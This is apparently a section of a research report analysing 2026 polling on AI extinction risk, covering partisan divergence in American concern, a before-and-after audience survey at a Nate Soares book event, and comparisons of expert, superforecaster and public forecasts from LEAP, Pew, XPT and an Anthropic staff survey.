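Ahead of the US election on 3 November, Trump was openly dismissing warnings that AI might destroy humanity. Voters who took their view of AI from politicians would have heard very different things about these warnings depending on whom they supported.

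British opinion is a rough check on this explanation because Britain had no midterm elections. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked British opinion to the same week of warnings. If Britons became more worried that week, American party politics can't be the only reason worry rose. But British opinion had already become much more negative by June, when the ONS found that 38% saw more risks than benefits, so "increasingly" in YouGov's title may refer to a longer trend.

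### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, YouGov found that American liberals and conservatives were almost equally concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, concern had risen by 19 points among liberals and fallen by one point among conservatives.

The liberal share of the national rise depends on the size of each group. A May poll by CBS News (2026) gives a reasonable estimate of those sizes. After weighting, about 27% of its 2,059 respondents called themselves liberal, 31% moderate and 31% conservative. The remaining 11% didn't fall into any of the three groups.

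A 19-point rise among 27% of the population adds 5.1 points to the national figure. A one-point fall among 31% takes away 0.3. The rest depends on moderates and people outside the three groups, who together make up about 42% of the population:

| Assumed rise among everyone else | National rise | Liberals' part of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 points | Slightly more than all |
| 9 points (halfway between liberals and conservatives) | 8.6 points | 60% |
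| 19 points (the same as liberals) | 12.7 points | 40% |

Liberals therefore account for more than half of the rise unless everyone else's concern went up by more than about 13 points. This assumes the groups were the same size in 2023 as in 2026, but modest changes in size would make little difference.

If the news had affected everyone equally, liberals would have contributed only 27% of the rise in concern, in proportion to their numbers. With a national rise of 8.6 points, for example, concern among conservatives would also have risen, from 45% to about 54%, but it fell to 44%.

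The 20-point difference between the two groups' changes is unlikely to be due to chance. If each poll had about 1,100 respondents, the difference is about three standard errors, even after some allowance for weighting. News that people interpreted according to their politics therefore fits the change since 2023 much better than a single piece of news that frightened everybody.

It isn't clear when liberals and conservatives moved apart. An October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking asked Americans about 16 possible harms from AI and found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern. In February and March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that a technology would end the human race. So there was at least some difference before the September warnings, though the two surveys asked different questions and grouped people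 differently.

| Question in 2026 | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (February–March; Democrats and Republicans) | 46% | 37% | 9 points |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (13–15 September; Harris and Trump voters) | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (September; liberals and conservatives) | 61% | 44% | 17 points |
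| AI is developing too fast (24–28 September; Democrats and Republicans) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| AI's risks are very serious (18–21 September; Democrats and Republicans) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |

The first two gaps are nearly the same size, although one poll came half a year before the warnings and the other in the middle of them. The polls therefore give no evidence that the parties suddenly split over extinction in September. The 17-point gap is wider, perhaps because people classed as liberal or conservative have stronger political views than people grouped by party or past vote. Age may also contribute, since American liberals tend to be younger than conservatives and young adults have become much more negative about AI.

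The partisan gaps are widest on how serious the risks are and how fast AI is developing. These questions are closer to the dispute between Trump and the companies, so Republicans may partly be answering out of support for the president. Even so, most Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause, compared with 58% of Harris voters.

Neither party had won the public's confidence on AI. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. Voters were not simply adopting established party positions, as they do on some older issues.

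### What happens when people hear the argument

An experiment can avoid many of these difficulties by measuring people's views immediately before and after they hear a warning. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of MIRI, tried this at a public book event on 11 March 2026. Soares spent about 13 minutes summarising the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions.

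About 180 people attended the event, and 89 of them completed the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming AI companies carried on largely without outside interference. They chose from seven ranges, and the average answer, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Afterwards, 29 people chose a higher range than before, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

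Those who knew least about the subject changed most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All these groups had given similar estimates beforehand, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with better-informed people. The result also resembles the forecasting tournaments, where people who had already thought hard about AI risk barely responded to further arguments. But the "expert" row covers just ten self-described experts, only two of whom changed their estimates.

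The event also made people more confident in their answers, and the share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Agreement with the extinction statement had little room to rise, going from 93% before the talk to 96% afterwards, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of answering the same questions twice in front of the person who had just made the case. The survey was anonymous, which reduces the pressure to agree with that person but doesn't remove it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who weren't convinced were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the true effect was smaller than six points.

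The audience was also very unlike the American public. They had come to hear why AI might kill everyone, and their average estimate was above 50% before Soares spoke. Even the 15 who had heard only "a little" about the subject were interested enough to attend. Most Americans who heard about Coxon's resignation got a headline or a short news report and couldn't ask questions. The average effect on them was therefore probably smaller, although far more of them were new to the argument.

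A randomised experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could give half of a national sample the extinction statement and the other half an unrelated text, then ask everyone the same question about extinction. They would still need to ask again some weeks later. Kestin and Soares measured opinion within about an hour of the talk, and a change that strong news or a good speaker produces that quickly may not last.

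## Experts and the public on the same questions

A few survey teams have asked experts and the public the same question, so the two groups' answers can be compared directly. Most of these teams asked only once, so their results can show how far apart the groups were but not whether the gap is narrowing.

Two measures keep these apart. The gap at one date is the public's answer minus the experts' answer. If 30% of the public and 50% of experts expect something, the gap is −20 points. If the figures a year later are 40% and 60%, both groups have moved a long way and the gap is still −20. The second measure is the change in the gap. With P for the public's answer, E for the experts' and the numbers 1 and 2 for the two dates, it is

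(P₂ − E₂) − (P₁ − E₁) = (P₂ − P₁) − (E₂ − E₁)

or how far the public moved minus how far the experts moved. The groups converge if the gap moves towards zero and diverge if it moves away from zero.

For very small probabilities, the gap between experts and the public can widen in percentage points while narrowing as a ratio. If the public's estimate rises from 1% to 2% and the experts' from 5% to 7%, the gap grows from 4 points to 5, but the experts' estimate goes from 5 times the public's to 3.5 times.

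### What LEAP's three groups expected in 2026

LEAP is the best source on gaps between expert and public judgments because the Forecasting Research Institute regularly uses it to survey experts, superforecasters and the public together. In May and June 2026, the institute asked all three groups how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. A few weeks earlier, it had asked them about AI's effects on the United States and on people's abilities over the next 20 years.

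| LEAP, spring 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Public minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% | −27 points |
| AI's effect on the US will be positive (share of people) | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% | −15.5 points |
| AI will make people better at solving problems (share) | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% | −24.1 points |
| AI will make people better at difficult decisions (share) | 58.3% | – | 36.9% | −21.4 points |
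| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships (share) | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% | −1.7 points |

The first row gives probabilities and the others give shares of people, so the −27 can't be ranked against the −15.5.

The public is more pessimistic about AI than experts are, but considers a major AI disaster much less likely. Superforecasters are the most optimistic of the three groups about AI's overall effect and also the most likely to expect a disaster. Across these groups, greater optimism about AI evidently doesn't mean a lower expectation of disaster.

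One reason is that the threshold for a "major harm event" is fairly low. An airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and $100 billion is about a third of 1% of annual US economic output. Someone can expect an event of that size within 24 years and still think AI will do far more good than harm. Most people think something similar about cars, which kill tens of thousands of Americans every year.

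Most of the harms the public worries about could happen without a disaster. Two-thirds of LEAP's public respondents expected AI to make people worse at forming relationships, and 39% expected it to make them worse at difficult decisions. When Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their fears in late 2025, the most common were job loss (64%) and cognitive dependency (56%). A slow loss of jobs and skills could leave the country worse off without any single event that would be counted in LEAP's survey.

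The public also expects less from the technology. In LEAP's first three waves, the public's median forecast showed less AI progress than the experts' in 71% of the comparable cases and more in 21%. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person eight hours with 80% reliability by 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Forecasters most often expected a harm event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be good enough to run a power grid has less reason to fear that it will cause a blackout or to hope that it will lead to new cures.

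Part of the 27-point gap between the public and experts may be a disagreement about timing. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that a harm event, if one happens, would come by 2035. Multiplying that by their overall estimates gives roughly 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters by 2035. Multiplying medians is crude, but these figures are close to the public's estimate of 35% by 2050.

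Timing is probably only part of the explanation, because 2037 still leaves thirteen years for something to go wrong. Some members of the public may also have written 35% to mean just "probably not".

### A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity

In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public about a far worse outcome, an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. Its summary gives the experts' forecasts, which depend heavily on how fast AI progresses, but not the public's. The 2026 gap between experts and the public on the question most relevant to this report is therefore unknown.

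Even a published figure would need careful handling, because the format of a question can change how the public compares with experts. In the surveys that accompanied the XPT in 2022, when college graduates estimated the chance of extinction caused by AI in percentages, their estimate was 1 percentage point below that of the tournament's experts and 1.62 points above that of its superforecasters. In the "1 in X" format, the graduates' estimate was almost zero. If the other groups' answers had stayed the same, this would have put the graduates 3 points below the experts and 0.38 points below the superforecasters, so the change in format would have moved them from more worried than the superforecasters to less worried.

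The harm-event question is much safer in this respect, because the answers to it are nowhere near zero.

### Pew's paired surveys

Two Pew surveys from 2024 found a much wider gap than LEAP did on AI's overall effect on the United States. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 American adults, surveyed in August, with 1,013 AI experts, surveyed between August and October. The experts lived in the United States and had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences. Some of those conferences dealt with business, policy or ethics, so the group is broader than ESPAI's.

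| Pew, 2024 | Experts | Public | Public minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 56% | 17% | −39 points |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% | +36 points |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% | +25 points |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% | +31 points |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% | +20 points |
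| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% | −4 points |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The gap between experts and the public is very large for general feelings about AI and for jobs, but it almost disappears for inaccurate information and bias, which were already familiar faults of AI systems by 2024. Despite their enthusiasm, 56% of the experts were more worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much, as were about six in ten of the public.

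Some of the 39-point gap arises because most of the experts were men. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country, and the overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of them were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the experts' figure would be just under 50% and the gap about 33 points, still far larger than any gap LEAP found on the same subject.

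The apparent narrowing of the gap between expert and public optimism from 2024 to 2026 is almost certainly not real. Across the two surveys, the experts' figure went from 56% to 57.5% and the public's from 17% to 42%, reducing the gap from 39 points to 15.5. A 25-point rise in public optimism should also appear in other polling, but the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI went from 51% to 52% over the same period. The share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71%.

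The makeup of the two samples explains the difference much better. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses. LEAP's public group has about 1,400 members, mostly people who were especially active in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population. Weighting can correct for age or education, but probably not for enjoying forecasting surveys. The near-identical expert figures may be partly a coincidence, since LEAP's experts include many economists and policy specialists.

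Pew has measured how the public's views changed, but apparently not how the experts' views did. On the question about concern and excitement, the share of the public that is concerned rose by 1 point, so the 36-point gap with experts has narrowed if the share of concerned experts has risen by more than 1 point since 2024. That seems quite likely after the staff warnings of 2026, but nobody has checked. On jobs, the public's figure rose by 7 points, so the gap has narrowed only if the experts' figure has risen from 39% to more than 46%.

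### Anthropic's staff and American adults

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), the newest paired survey, comes from the AI company Anthropic and compares its staff with American adults. According to a Korean summary of the work, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults answered mostly the same questions in August 2026.

Staff were much more likely than the public to expect major advances in AI by 2030. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39% of adults. When asked about their own jobs, more than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of what they do now. Only 5% of American workers thought the same about theirs.

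Anthropic's employees are not a neutral sample of experts, because they chose to work at a company whose success depends on rapid progress, many of them stand to gain from it, and some see new models before anyone else does. They also know the technology extremely well, so their forecasts may be right. But the −52 measures the gap between one company's staff and the public, and a survey of university researchers could find a much smaller gap.

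Another problem with the question about one's own work is that each respondent is judging a different job. A software engineer and a nurse could agree completely about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still give very different answers. Part of the gap between "more than half" and 5% may therefore reflect differences between jobs rather than disagreement about AI.

Sacher and colleagues also found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups seem to reason similarly about jobs but start from different expectations of the technology. The key findings cover AI's abilities, productivity and jobs, so they don't show whether the public would give higher estimates of catastrophe risk if it expected AI to become as powerful as Anthropic's staff expect.

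### The one question both groups answered twice

Only one question appears to have gone twice to both experts and the public since 2022, and it is about AI's importance. In the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP's participants placed AI's likely impact by 2040 on its ten-level scale, which the writer and forecaster Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Participants gave each level a probability, and the Forecasting Research Institute averaged the results:

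| Expected level of AI's impact by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Gap: public minus experts | −0.68 | −0.81 | −0.13 |
| Gap: public minus superforecasters | −0.32 | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Experts, superforecasters and the public all raised their estimates, but the public's estimates started lowest and rose least. The public's gap with the experts grew by about a fifth, and its gap with the superforecasters doubled. The experts' and superforecasters' estimates moved closer together.

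The changes in the public's gaps with experts and with superforecasters are each roughly two standard errors, so they are probably real but not certain. The institute's summary gives no margins of error, so these standard errors are estimates. In the summary, 15% of participants rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one, a pattern that individual changes with a standard deviation of about 0.9 would produce. Of the 399 experts and superforecasters who started, 264 answered both times. If the same proportion of every group stayed, there were about 220 experts, 40 superforecasters and 930 members of the public. The standard error is then about 0.07 for the change in the gap with experts and 0.15 for the change in the gap with superforecasters. The true errors may be larger, because weighting adds noise to the public's average.

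The levels are also only ranked, so "doubled" would be correct only if going from credit cards to electricity were as big a change as going from electricity to agriculture, and nobody can say that it is.

The scale measures how important people expect AI to be, whether for good or ill, so a growing gap in expected importance is not direct evidence about catastrophe risk. A technology could reach level 9 by ending most disease or by killing a tenth of humanity. An expert who moved AI up a level might have become more hopeful, more frightened, or both. In 2026, experts placed AI's impact slightly higher than superforecasters did but gave a lower chance of a major harm event.

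Much of the movement was also in the middle of the scale. The share of experts who gave their highest probability to level 8, which means AI will matter about as much as electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, level 8 replaced level 7 as the most common first choice. A person can move to level 8 without considering the end of civilisation. On average, experts in 2026 gave only 11% to level 10, which presumably covers the most extreme outcomes.

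LEAP's experts think faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe, so a public that expects less from AI might also see less danger in it. The harm-event results fit that idea, but they come from a single date, so they can't show that the public's estimate of the risk of disaster has fallen relative to the experts' along with its estimate of AI's importance.

### The comparisons nobody can make

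For nearly everything else, at least one of the four answers needed to calculate a change is missing:

| Question | When experts answered | When the public answered |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an extinction-level outcome (ESPAI) | 2022 and 2023 | No matching survey |
| Chance of extinction caused by AI (XPT) | 2022 | 2022 |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people (LEAP) | 2026 | 2026, figure not in the summary |
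| Concern that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | No matching survey | Repeatedly since April 2023 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 2024 | Six times from 2021 to 2026 |
| AI's importance by 2040 (LEAP) | 2025 and 2026 | 2025 and 2026 |

The October 2023 survey of voters and AI researchers also captured only one date.

It is not known how much the gap between expert and public estimates of extinction risk changed in the year after ChatGPT's release. Experts' answers to the extinction questions that Grace and colleagues repeated hardly changed, so any change in the gap would have come almost entirely from the public. Two ordinary polls with the same wording, one before the release and one after, would have been enough to measure it, but no pollster is known to have run them. Monmouth's two polls can't be used instead, because they counted worried people and did not ask for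 probabilities.

Nobody can say whether experts and the public have converged or diverged since 2022 in how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, how worried they are about one, or how high they would rank it among other problems. The evidence on timelines is only slightly better. The public has repeatedly expected slower progress than LEAP's experts, but nobody seems to have asked both groups the same question twice about when advanced AI will arrive.

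Experts and the public answered questions about similar catastrophic outcomes in the XPT and, four years later, in LEAP, but the two projects sampled different people. The public sample was college graduates in 2022 and a weighted American panel in LEAP, and the experts changed as well. Any change in the gap between experts and the public could come entirely from these differences in sampling.

LEAP could fix this by asking the same people again. Its tenth wave, which the institute describes in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, turned to AI's benefits, including life expectancy, economic growth and deaths from disease. The panel is due to run until 2028. If it repeated the ninth wave's catastrophe questions, the new answers could be compared with those given before both the US government's order against Anthropic and the staff warnings of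 September.
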